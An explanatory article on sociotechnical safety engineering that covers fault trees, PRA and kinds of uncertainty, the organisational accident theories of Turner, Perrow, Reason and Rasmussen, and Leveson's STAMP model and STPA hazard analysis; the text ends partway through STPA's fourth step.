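# Sociotechnical safety engineering and its treatment of uncertainty about causes

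## What is sociotechnical safety engineering, and what can be uncertain about a cause?

Sociotechnical safety engineering is a branch of safety engineering that studies how accidents arise when machines, software, people, organisations and regulators interact. It offers ways to find these dangers before anyone is harmed. Its practitioners work on systems such as aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and hospitals. The best known is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Others who shaped the field include the engineer Jens Rasmussen, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel.

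Much of sociotechnical safety engineering consists of reasoning about causes, which are often uncertain. An engineer may suspect that tired maintenance crews make a leak more likely, without knowing whether they do, how, or by how much. The field's methods differ a good deal in what an analyst can do with such a suspicion.

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations, procedures, software and equipment that together produce an outcome. Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, adds that neither the people nor the technology could produce that outcome alone. Some authors, such as Leong, Kelly and Alexander (2017), in *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems*, shorten the term to STS, which also often stands for science and technology studies, a separate field of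 social research.

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as death, wrecked equipment, pollution or a failed mission. An accident is an event that produces a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in the environment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for Leveson's own method, gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where the hazard is a release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city. Engineers cannot control the wind, so they concentrate on the release. In this vocabulary, a failed brake or a distracted operator is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could reach a hazard.

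### Safety and reliability

A system can be unsafe even if nothing in it breaks. Leveson (2011) argues this in *Engineering a Safer World*, and calls the opposite assumption one of the most pervasive in engineering. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. A system can therefore meet every specified requirement and still do harm, if its designers left out requirements needed to prevent that harm.

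Her example of a reliable but unsafe system is a chemical plant that consistently makes its product while releasing toxic material. For the opposite case, a safe but unreliable system, she points to fail-safe design, in which engineers make a system fail into a harmless state. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red whenever its circuit breaks. If the circuit breaks every week, the signal is unreliable and the trains run late, but the fault doesn't cause a collision. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but when it does rupture, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

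Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable losses, while the international standard IEC 61508, which Qureshi quotes, defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of injury or damage to health. The difference matters because "risk" usually includes a judgement of how likely an accident is, and Leveson distrusts such judgements.

### Four older methods

The field defined itself against four older methods. They differ in where the analyst starts and in what counts as a cause.

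In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forwards from a system's components, listing the ways each can fail and what each failure would do to the whole system. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the example of two amplifiers that run in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Ninety per cent of failures leave an amplifier's circuit open, which does no harm while the other amplifier works. Five per cent are short circuits, which disable the whole system. The last five per cent are spread across 28 other failure modes, all of which the handbook counts as critical as a precaution. This gives a 2 in 10,000 chance that a single failure disables the system, and half of that figure comes from the modes about which least is known. In an FMEA, then, a cause is one component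 failing in one way. Combinations of failures soon become too many to list.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one undesired event, which the analyst puts at the top of a diagram. The analyst asks what would bring that event about, then what would bring those things about, and so on down to events simple enough to be given a probability. Two main kinds of junction connect the events. Below an AND-gate, all the lower events must happen before the upper one does, and together they are its cause. Below an OR-gate, any one of them is enough. Vesely and colleagues insist that the events below an OR-gate are more exact descriptions of the event above it, not causes of it. For example, "valve closed through human error" is one way for "valve closed" to be true.

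Their first full example is a tank that a pump fills in 60 seconds. A pressure switch should then open a relay and so stop the pump. If the switch sticks, a timer should open the same relay by another route. The tree yields five combinations of failures that would burst the tank. Three of them pair the pressure switch with some other part. The remaining two are single failures: the tank itself gives way, or the contacts of the pump's relay stick, so that neither switch nor timer can stop the pump. With the failure probabilities that the authors assume, the chance of a rupture is

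5 × 10⁻⁶ (tank) + 3 × 10⁻⁵ (relay) + 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ (the three pairs) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 3.5 in 100,000 (the handbook prints 3.4). The relay accounts for 86 per cent of it.

A cause in a fault tree is thus a set of faults that together suffice for the top event. The faults can be human errors as well as broken parts, and the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) adds software errors. But the worst defect that Vesely and colleagues find in their tank is a design error, which is not among the five combinations. The system monitors its own controls when it should monitor the pressure. They advise adding a relief valve and removing the timer.

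Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) was developed in the chemical industry. A team goes through the design of a plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if a quantity such as flow or pressure deviated from what the designers intended, for instance if there were no flow or too much pressure. The team also looks for whatever might produce the deviation, which counts as its cause. Leveson and Thomas note that HAZOP starts from a deviation while the other methods start from a failure, but they still class it with the methods that model an accident as a chain of events.

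Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the frequency of whole accidents. The analyst starts from an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe in a reactor, and draws an event tree that branches on whether each safeguard works. Fault trees are used to calculate the branch probabilities. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along one path gives the frequency of that accident sequence. Adding the frequencies of the sequences that end badly gives a total, such as the expected number of times per year that the reactor core is damaged. A cause in a PRA is an event in such a sequence, and its importance is its contribution to the total.

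Methods such as fault tree analysis work best when a component breaks. Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which nothing broke. In one, a car-hire company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries and turned off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst could include this event in a fault tree, but only after thinking of it, and a list of component failures would not have prompted the thought. Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP, which attributes losses to inadequate control over how a system behaves.

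### What an analyst may not know

Engineers distinguish two broad kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness. For example, nobody can say on which day a relay will stick, and further study won't change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often relays of this type stick or whether heat makes them worse, and study can reduce it. A PRA expresses the randomness through its probabilities, but there is also epistemic uncertainty about whether those probabilities and the tree that contains them are sound. In *Uncertainty characterization in risk analysis for decision-making practice*, Zio and Pedroni identify sources of uncertainty at every stage of the analysis, from the description of the system to the final judgement of the risk.

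Epistemic uncertainty can itself be known or unknown, depending on whose knowledge is considered. Leong and colleagues imagine a safety meeting before a flight trial, where the operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile. The design documents give no operating limits, and the project managers had noticed this gap but never followed it up, so this is a known uncertainty. A junior engineer wonders whether the pilot, who has several tasks to carry out in flight, might become distracted, but he keeps quiet because he is not sure that the point matters. His colleagues are unaware of this uncertainty, so for them it remains unknown.

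A written analysis can obscure even a known uncertainty. In the notation of the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a diamond marks an event that the analyst has not traced further, either because the event hardly matters or because the analyst lacked the information. Someone who reads the finished tree cannot tell from the symbol which reason applied.

NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), which the agency revised in 2017, has a finer division of epistemic uncertainty, into completeness, model and parameter uncertainty. Its authors had reactors in mind, but the division fits any method that traces losses to causes. The tank will serve to show it, with the recommended relief valve in place and an operator who watches a pressure gauge and can stop the pump by hand. Suppose that the pump overruns once in ten years, that the valve then sticks 1 time in 100, and that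 the operator misses the rising pressure 1 time in 10. (These are made-up numbers.) If the tank bursts only when all three things happen, then

bursts per year = 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

which is one burst in 10,000 years.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether causes are missing from an analysis. For example, a fitter may have shut off the relief valve for maintenance and forgotten to reopen it. If this puts the valve out of action 1 per cent of the time, it adds a second route to a burst about as likely as the first, and the true frequency is about double the calculated one. NRC separates omissions that analysts know about, such as a plant's lack of an earthquake analysis, from those nobody has recognised. Analysts can deal with a known omission by extending the model, or by showing with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that it makes little difference. They can't do that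 for a cause nobody has thought of, so NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins. Analysts can also miss ordinary causes. Vesely and colleagues report that the most common mistake among students who attempt their tank example is to jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch. These students miss the failure of the pump's relay, which makes up 86 per cent of the risk.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the causal links are right. Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the operator's attention does not depend on the valve. But an operator who has seen the valve work every time may stop looking at the gauge. If nobody is looking, the tank bursts whenever the pump overruns and the valve sticks, which is once in 1,000 years. That is ten times as often as the multiplication predicts, even though the model included all three causes. NRC speaks of model uncertainty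 where there are several ways to model something and none is clearly more correct, and it gives the failure modes of digital controls as one source. Analysts usually choose one model and then test how much the result would change under another. NRC also lets them skip the alternatives if they adopt a "consensus model", one that has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. That is a sensible rule for a regulator who has to reach a decision, but the plant may still behave differently from the model.

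Parameter uncertainty is doubt about how often or how strongly the causes operate. For example, the valve might stick 1 time in 20, which would make bursts five times as frequent as first calculated. PRA's most mature techniques address this kind of uncertainty. The analyst replaces each number with a probability distribution over possible values and carries the spread through to the result. But the data are often limited, because most of these failures are rare and maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped the part from doing its job.

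The three kinds of uncertainty overlap. One analyst might treat the inattentive operator as a link missing from the model, while another might raise the 1 in 10 estimate. NRC says one can argue that there is no precise distinction between model and parameter uncertainty. The three questions are still worth asking separately because their answers call for different work. For example, spending a year measuring how often relief valves stick would not reveal the forgetful fitter.

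A manager's decision to cut maintenance hours may in turn have affected the fitter's work. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes a similar possibility, in which financial pressure leads a company to drop its plan to lower the operating pressure as a tank ages. NRC names organisational factors and ageing as effects that PRAs typically leave out, and one reason it gives is that analysts have not agreed on how to include them. This omission is a known gap in a PRA's completeness, whereas organisational factors are a large part of what sociotechnical safety engineering has to explain.

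## How did organisations come to be seen as causes of accidents?

The idea of studying machines and the organisation of work together came from British coal mines, where researchers were looking for ways to raise output. In 1949 the industry had recently come under state ownership, productivity lagged behind mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups in a new seam running the whole mining cycle themselves and swapping tasks and shifts. This was unusual, because mechanised "longwall" mining had split the job into single tasks, with one man to each task and supervisors to coordinate them. In the new seam, absenteeism was low, accidents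 were infrequent and output was high. Trist concluded that the equipment did not dictate a single way of organising the work. He proposed treating a workplace as a "socio-technical system", whose results depend on how well its social organisation fits its technology.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two longwall teams that worked the same seam at neighbouring pits. The conventional team had 38 men in 14 groups, and each group was paid for its own task. The cuttermen, who were paid by the yard, didn't mind leaving coal for others to dig out. The fillers, who were paid by the ton, set roof supports with little thought for the men who had to remove them. In the other team, 41 men shared one wage and rotated through the tasks. The conventional team lost 6.8 per cent of its possible shifts to accidents, and the rotating team lost 3.2 per cent.

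These figures measure absence, not the number of accidents. The rotating team also missed fewer shifts through sickness or for no stated reason, so its injured men may have returned to work sooner. A comparison of two teams is weak evidence about safety in any case. But the comparison suggested a kind of cause that a list of equipment failures would not include, since the pay rules affected how carefully men set the timber that held up the roof.

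### Turner's ignored signals

Unlike the Tavistock researchers, the British sociologist Barry Turner mainly studied accidents. His paper *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters and looked for what the disasters had in common. His book *Man-made Disasters* (1978) extended the work to other British accidents.

Turner divided a disaster into stages, as Bills, Costello and Cattani describe in *Barry Turner* (2023). At first, people share beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. During the "incubation period" that follows, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. Eventually another event sets off the disaster, and the survivors revise their beliefs.

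He gave several reasons why the signals go unnoticed. People may hold rigid beliefs, or be busy with a "decoy", a lesser problem that hides a bigger one. They may dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. Information gets lost in complicated situations, safety rules go out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. The 1966 disaster at Aberfan in Wales, where colliery waste slid onto a village school, fits the pattern. According to the University of Oxford, the waste had built up over fifty years above underground springs, and many warnings that it was unstable went unheeded.

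Turner thought an organisation can often foresee the causes of a disaster, because warning signs appear beforehand. He did not think this made prevention easy. Bills and colleagues quote his warning against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight, and his acknowledgement that uncertainty can be reduced only so far.

They also quote Charles Perrow's serious objection that accident investigators examine only the systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't. Suppose a hundred collieries received complaints about their waste tips and one tip slid. The complaint about that tip would look damning in the inquiry's report, but complaints would have been a poor predictor of slides. A complaint might still have justified sending an engineer to look, since a visit takes very little effort compared with the harm done if a tip buries a school.

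### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow, an American sociologist, thought that some accidents give no usable warning. His theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor core partly melted. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) retells his account. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were wrongly closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the control room light that indicated this. A relief valve then malfunctioned, and its indicator light misled the operators about its position. None of these faults was remarkable, but the operators could not work out what state the reactor was in. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

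Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argues that accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in unexpected ways that Perrow calls "either not visible or not immediately comprehensible", whereas on an assembly line each step affects the next and people can see what is going on. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, so people have little chance to step in. A system can have one property without the other. Perrow describes a university as complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and the administration can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, and the failure of one component brings on the failure of others.

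His reasoning starts from the fact that every large system has small faults all the time, such as stuck valves and blown fuses. Engineers cannot eliminate them all, and almost all of them are harmless. But the number of possible combinations is enormous. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible groups of three. If each group had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing together and causing an accident, then

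accidents per year = 166,000,000 × 0.000000001 ≈ 0.17

or about one every six years. (The numbers are invented.) Nobody could examine 166 million combinations, and any single one would seem too unlikely to bother with. Complexity thus prevents engineers from foreseeing the accident, and it prevents operators from understanding it as it unfolds. Tight coupling takes away the time they would need to recover.

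The usual remedy is to add backups, but these add parts and therefore interactions. Backups can also make people overconfident. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and managers who knew that the first might fail in the cold relied on the second. The first ring failed and caused the second to fail, and the shuttle broke up.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and he did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents. He did not deny that engineers could have prevented any particular accident had they known about it beforehand. They could have fitted a near-perfect valve at Three Mile Island, as Downer notes. But they could not do the same for every component, so the only complete protection is not to build such systems.

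The argument is sound, but we can't tell from it how often normal accidents happen. That depends on how many combinations are dangerous, which a designer can change. In most groups of three parts, the parts don't affect one another.

Perrow thought that simple component failures, unlike normal accidents, are avoidable if engineers are careful enough, but Downer disagrees. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had believed that metal straps in the aircraft's skin would stop any crack before it became dangerous, and that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Instead, tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that results from a well-founded engineering belief that turns out to be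 false. It is an example of unrecognised model uncertainty. The case doesn't fit the definition perfectly, though, because the industry already knew that flaws in early 737 fuselages caused cracking, which looks a lot like one of Turner's signals.

### High reliability organisations

A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite approach from Perrow and studied hazardous organisations that seldom had accidents, mainly aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The group included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, and the psychologist Karl Weick developed their ideas further.

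*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises what the group found. People in these organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations and pay close attention to daily operations. Several people check the same thing. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. In a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The researchers concluded that an organisation can avoid even Perrow's accidents by cultivating the right behaviour and attitudes. On this view, small failures are worth pursuing because they may reveal a larger problem in time to deal with it.

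### Can accident records settle the dispute?

Leveson and colleagues argue that neither a plane crash, which seems to support Perrow, nor a long decline in crashes, which seems to support the Berkeley group, settles the disagreement. They give the example of alarming near-misses with US nuclear weapons, which the political scientist Scott Sagan collected. Readers can conclude from these either that the country was lucky or that its defences worked.

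The dispute is hard to settle partly because of how each side makes its case. Perrow gives no rate for his inevitable accidents, so a plant could run safely for fifty years without proving him wrong. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) report in *Reconciliation can lead to better application* that he also held normal accidents to be inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good safety records, so one with a bad record would have been left out even if it had followed the same practices.

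Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how many accidents it had. If air traffic control had few accidents, he might have assumed that it "must" be simple or loosely coupled and then looked for evidence of that. He suggested testing the scheme with stricter definitions on systems outside his book.

One could test whether complex, tightly coupled industries have more accidents than others, and Leveson and colleagues say they do not. Perrow puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous category, yet there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion, and airliners seldom crash. Mining, which he ranks much lower, has always been dangerous. But this is not a fair test of Perrow's claim, which concerns only accidents that arise from unexpected interactions, because the overall accident rate includes all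 kinds. Leveson and colleagues also say in the same paper that comparing the risks of systems with different hazards makes little sense, an objection that applies to their own comparison of airliners with mines.

Their argument about design is stronger. Perrow classifies whole industries, but engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled each system will be. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes, so it is loosely coupled by design. This counts against Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in certain technologies. It also weakens the Berkeley group's case, because if air traffic control was never complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, its good record doesn't show that people can manage such a system safely.

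Leveson and colleagues also doubt that high reliability practices would work elsewhere. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini described organisations that knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing" and whose technology changed slowly, but most companies have neither advantage. On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, safety conflicts with few other goals, because the crew can postpone flying in bad weather. NASA managers, by contrast, said that safety came first while giving shuttle staff a screensaver counting down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station.

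The authority to abort a landing may not transfer well either. Aborting is nearly always safe on a carrier with little traffic around it. At busy airports, some pilots who aborted have nearly hit aircraft they had no way of knowing about, which were taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues would keep the pilot's right to abort and change the runways or procedures.

Finally, they argue that both camps confuse safety with reliability and assume that accidents begin with a failure. They conclude that the risk of an accident depends on how the particular system is designed and on what its engineers and managers don't know about it, so accidents are neither normal nor abnormal for an industry as a whole.

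### Reason's slices and Rasmussen's drift

The psychologist James Reason proposed the Swiss cheese model, which many investigators now use. It represents an organisation's defences, such as alarms, training and inspections, as slices of cheese with holes in them. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes by people such as pilots and operators that have almost immediate effects. Others come from latent conditions, such as a bad design or a staffing cut, which can lie dormant for years. Reason said this kind of explanation built on Turner's idea of incubation.

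The picture helps an investigator look beyond the last person to touch the controls, but it doesn't identify the holes or explain why they line up. Like the tank's valve and operator, the defences may not fail independently, since one budget cut might weaken them all.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, tried to explain why defences weaken together. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he treats safety as a problem of control that runs through several levels of society. A government passes laws, which regulators and industry associations turn into rules. Companies turn the rules into policies, managers make plans, and staff carry out the work. The hazardous process itself is at the bottom. Instructions pass down, and information about what is happening should pass back up. But technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. Different academic disciplines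 also study different levels, so few researchers see how decisions at one level affect another.

He did not think investigators could explain accidents by looking for broken rules. Nobody follows every rule to the letter, and civil servants who want to disrupt their own offices "work to rule", which means doing exactly what the rules require. An investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, which helps explain why accident reviews blame human error so often (in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, he says).

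Rasmussen instead asked what pushes behaviour in a particular direction. He pictured work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes intolerable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers save effort to avoid overload. People try small variations in how they work, and these two pressures favour the cheaper and easier ones. Over time, the work tends to drift towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign pushes the other way only while it lasts.

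Layers of defence make this drift harder to see. When a worker skips one check and the others hold, the shortcut looks harmless, but its safety depends on what people in other departments are doing. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced its stability. The company had also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different, and the crew worked under time pressure. Each decision made sense to the people who made it, but none of them could see how it would combine with the others. Rasmussen also invented AcciMap, which charts such decisions by level.

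His account implies that analysts can foresee the direction of drift, even if they cannot say which event will cause the accident. If one trigger had not occurred, he argues, another probably would have. He therefore wanted organisations to find the boundary of safe work and make it visible to the people near it. Adding a safety margin may not help, because people adapt to it, as some drivers did to anti-lock brakes.

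He still thought PRA was useful in places such as nuclear plants. The operators could treat its assumptions about maintenance and testing as a list of conditions to monitor, so that they would notice if the plant no longer matched the analysis.

The evidence for drift comes largely from court reports on accidents such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. Perrow's objection to accident investigations also applies here. Many ferry companies cut costs without losing a ship, so showing that cost pressure causes accidents requires studying those companies too.

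### From missiles to the Therac-25

Engineers had meanwhile developed their own approach, called system safety, in the US Air Force's ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Several missiles had blown up in their silos, and because missiles have no pilots, the explosions could not be attributed to pilot error. The military responded by requiring contractors to look for hazards from the start of a design and to keep track of them until the system went out of service. It set out the approach in a standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. Engineers were to eliminate a hazard if they could, and to rely on warnings and training only when they had no better option.

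Nancy Leveson came from this tradition and applied it to software. She and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. In some cases, an operator corrected the treatment settings so quickly that the software set up part of the machine for one type of beam and part for another. Earlier models had hardware locks that blocked the beam in such a state, but the Therac-25 relied on its software.

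After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They at first suspected a faulty switch, so they redesigned that part of the machine. The manufacturer announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but more patients received overdoses after the redesign.

Leveson and Turner argued in 1993 that correcting individual software errors would not have made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine safe. The manufacturer had trusted its software too much and had no adequate procedure for following up accident reports. Leveson later included both engineering and organisational causes in STAMP, an accident model that combines system safety's focus on hazards with Rasmussen's levels of control.

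## How do Leveson's accident model and hazard analysis work?

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. She built two methods on it. Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for ways a system could cause a loss, ideally before the system is built. Investigators use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after a loss. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less so in the process industries, where HAZOP is common.

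### Safety as a control problem

STAMP starts from the idea that safety is an emergent property, one that arises from the way a system's parts interact and that no part has alone. Nobody can tell whether a valve is safe by examining only the valve, because its safety depends on the plant around it, including what flows through the pipe and what else opens or closes at the same time. Weight, by contrast, is not emergent, since an engineer can weigh the parts of an aircraft separately and add up the results.

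Leveson therefore expresses safety as a set of constraints on how the whole system behaves. For example, the pressure in a reactor must stay below a certain level, and aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart. Something has to enforce these constraints. If every airline chose its own routes and times, each flight might be sound in itself, but they could still all try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic controllers exist to prevent that. In STAMP, a loss happens when the system's controls do not adequately enforce a safety constraint. A broken part is one way this can happen, so STAMP includes the older model of accidents as chains of failures as a special case.

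Control works through a feedback loop, in which a controller (a person, computer or organisation) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and pilots who feel this ease off the brakes. The simulator's software left out the dip, so the pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer. Giving the pilots the missing feedback was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

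A controller decides what to do based on its process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. A human operator carries this model in her head, while a computer stores it in variables. The model can be wrong from the start, perhaps because of poor training. It can also become wrong later if feedback is false, late or missing, or if the controller misinterprets the feedback.

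A wrong process model can destroy a system in which every part works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software was meant to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for them, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The programmers had also made the software start early, to spread the processor's workload, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though the sensors, engines and software all worked as specified. They present this as settled fact, but the lander sent back no data from its descent, and investigators could only call it the most probable cause of the loss.

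Most systems contain many feedback loops. Leveson arranges them in a control structure, a diagram in which authority runs from top to bottom. In a chemical plant, a computer controls the reactor's valves and operators supervise the computer. Managers control the operators through training, staffing and written procedures. Head office controls the managers, and a regulator oversees the company. Instructions pass down and feedback passes up, as in Rasmussen's levels. Each controller, whether a person or a computer, has a process model. A manager who wrongly thinks that the night shift knows how to restart a reactor has an incorrect process model, as does software that registers a landing in mid-air.

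Rasmussen treated design and manufacture only as inputs, but Leveson gives them their own column in her diagram. Designers need to tell operators what they assumed about maintenance and use, and operators need to tell designers what goes wrong. The arrows in the diagram show who has authority over whom, but that authority need not always be obeyed. For example, air traffic controllers instruct pilots, but pilots may disobey when safety requires it.

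Leveson uses the word "control" broadly enough to cover insurance, workplace culture and self-interest. She writes in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. The drawback of this breadth is that no accident could prove STAMP wrong, since almost anything that contributes to an accident can count as inadequate control. STAMP is better judged by whether it leads analysts to causes that they can do something about and would otherwise miss.

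### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas use the wheel brakes of an airliner to teach STPA. In the first step, the analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. The list should usually have no more than seven to ten hazards. It should leave out causes such as brake failure, because naming one cause this early makes the others easier to overlook.

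Analysts can divide a broad hazard into narrower ones. For example, an aircraft on the ground may come too close to something because it slows too little after landing, or because it slows during take-off after V1, the point beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as a requirement that the aircraft slow at a certain rate within a certain number of seconds of landing. The handbook leaves these numbers "TBD" (to be determined) because they depend on the aircraft.

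The second step is to draw the control structure. The flight crew are at the top, with a computer called the brake system control unit below them and the brakes below that. The crew can brake by hand or arm the unit's "autobrake", which brakes automatically on landing or when the crew abandon a take-off. The unit also releases and reapplies the brakes in quick pulses if the wheels skid. The crew have to monitor all this and switch the unit off if it malfunctions.

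From these responsibilities, the analysts work out what information each controller needs and what feedback would provide it. To brake automatically on landing, the control unit needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, such as one from a switch that detects weight on the wheels. To detect a skid, it needs the wheel speed. To switch off a faulty unit, the crew need some indication of the fault. Drawing the diagram can already reveal a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can give the same part conflicting commands.

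In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the autobrake illustrates:

| How the control action is unsafe | Example | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The armed autobrake does not brake after landing | The aircraft slows too little |
| The controller gives it | The autobrake brakes during a normal take-off | The aircraft slows after V1 or gains too little speed |
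| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The autobrake waits too long after touchdown | The aircraft slows too little |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The autobrake stops before the aircraft is down to taxiing speed | The aircraft slows too little |

The category of giving a command also includes giving it in the wrong amount or direction. For example, the autobrake might brake too gently after landing, or harder on one side, which would turn the aircraft.

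A full description of an unsafe control action has five parts. For braking during take-off, these are the source (the autobrake), the type ("provides"), the control action (the brake command), the context ("during a normal take-off"), and a link to the hazard. The context matters most, because engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context.

The context of an unsafe control action has to describe the true state of the aircraft, not the controller's process model. "The autobrake brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" would be a mistake at this stage, because it gives a reason for the braking and might lead the analysts to overlook others. Analysts treat people in the same way as software. For example, it is unsafe for the crew to leave the control unit on when the brakes behave abnormally, or to switch it off when the brakes are working and the runway is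 slippery. The analysts then turn each unsafe control action into a rule for the controller, such as "the autobrake must not brake during a normal take-off".

John Thomas, Leveson's co-author, set out to make this step more systematic in his 2013 MIT doctoral dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. He says that the use of STPA until then had been "ad-hoc with no rigorous procedures". In his formal version, an unsafe control action has four main elements, and its context is divided into variables, each with its possible values. Analysts can then list the combinations of values in a table and ask, for each one, whether giving the command would be hazardous and whether withholding it would be.

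One of Thomas's examples is a controller that opens the doors of a train. Suppose that only three things matter: whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency on board. Each has two possible values, so

number of contexts = 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

In this example, which uses a simplified set of variables, opening the doors is hazardous in all four contexts where the train is moving. Keeping them shut is hazardous when the train has stopped and there is an emergency. Ten two-valued variables would give 1,024 contexts. Thomas developed ways to simplify such tables and automate part of the work.

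A table like this covers every combination of the variables it lists, but an analyst can still leave out a variable. Someone who did not think of emergencies would list only four contexts, and nothing in the table would show that any were missing. Leveson and Thomas call the four ways that giving or withholding a command can be unsafe "provably complete". That is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But no such proof covers the contexts, so completeness uncertainty remains.

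The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas call these explanations loss scenarios. Take the armed autobrake that does not brake after landing. The control unit might simply have failed. Or its process model might be wrong in one of two ways:

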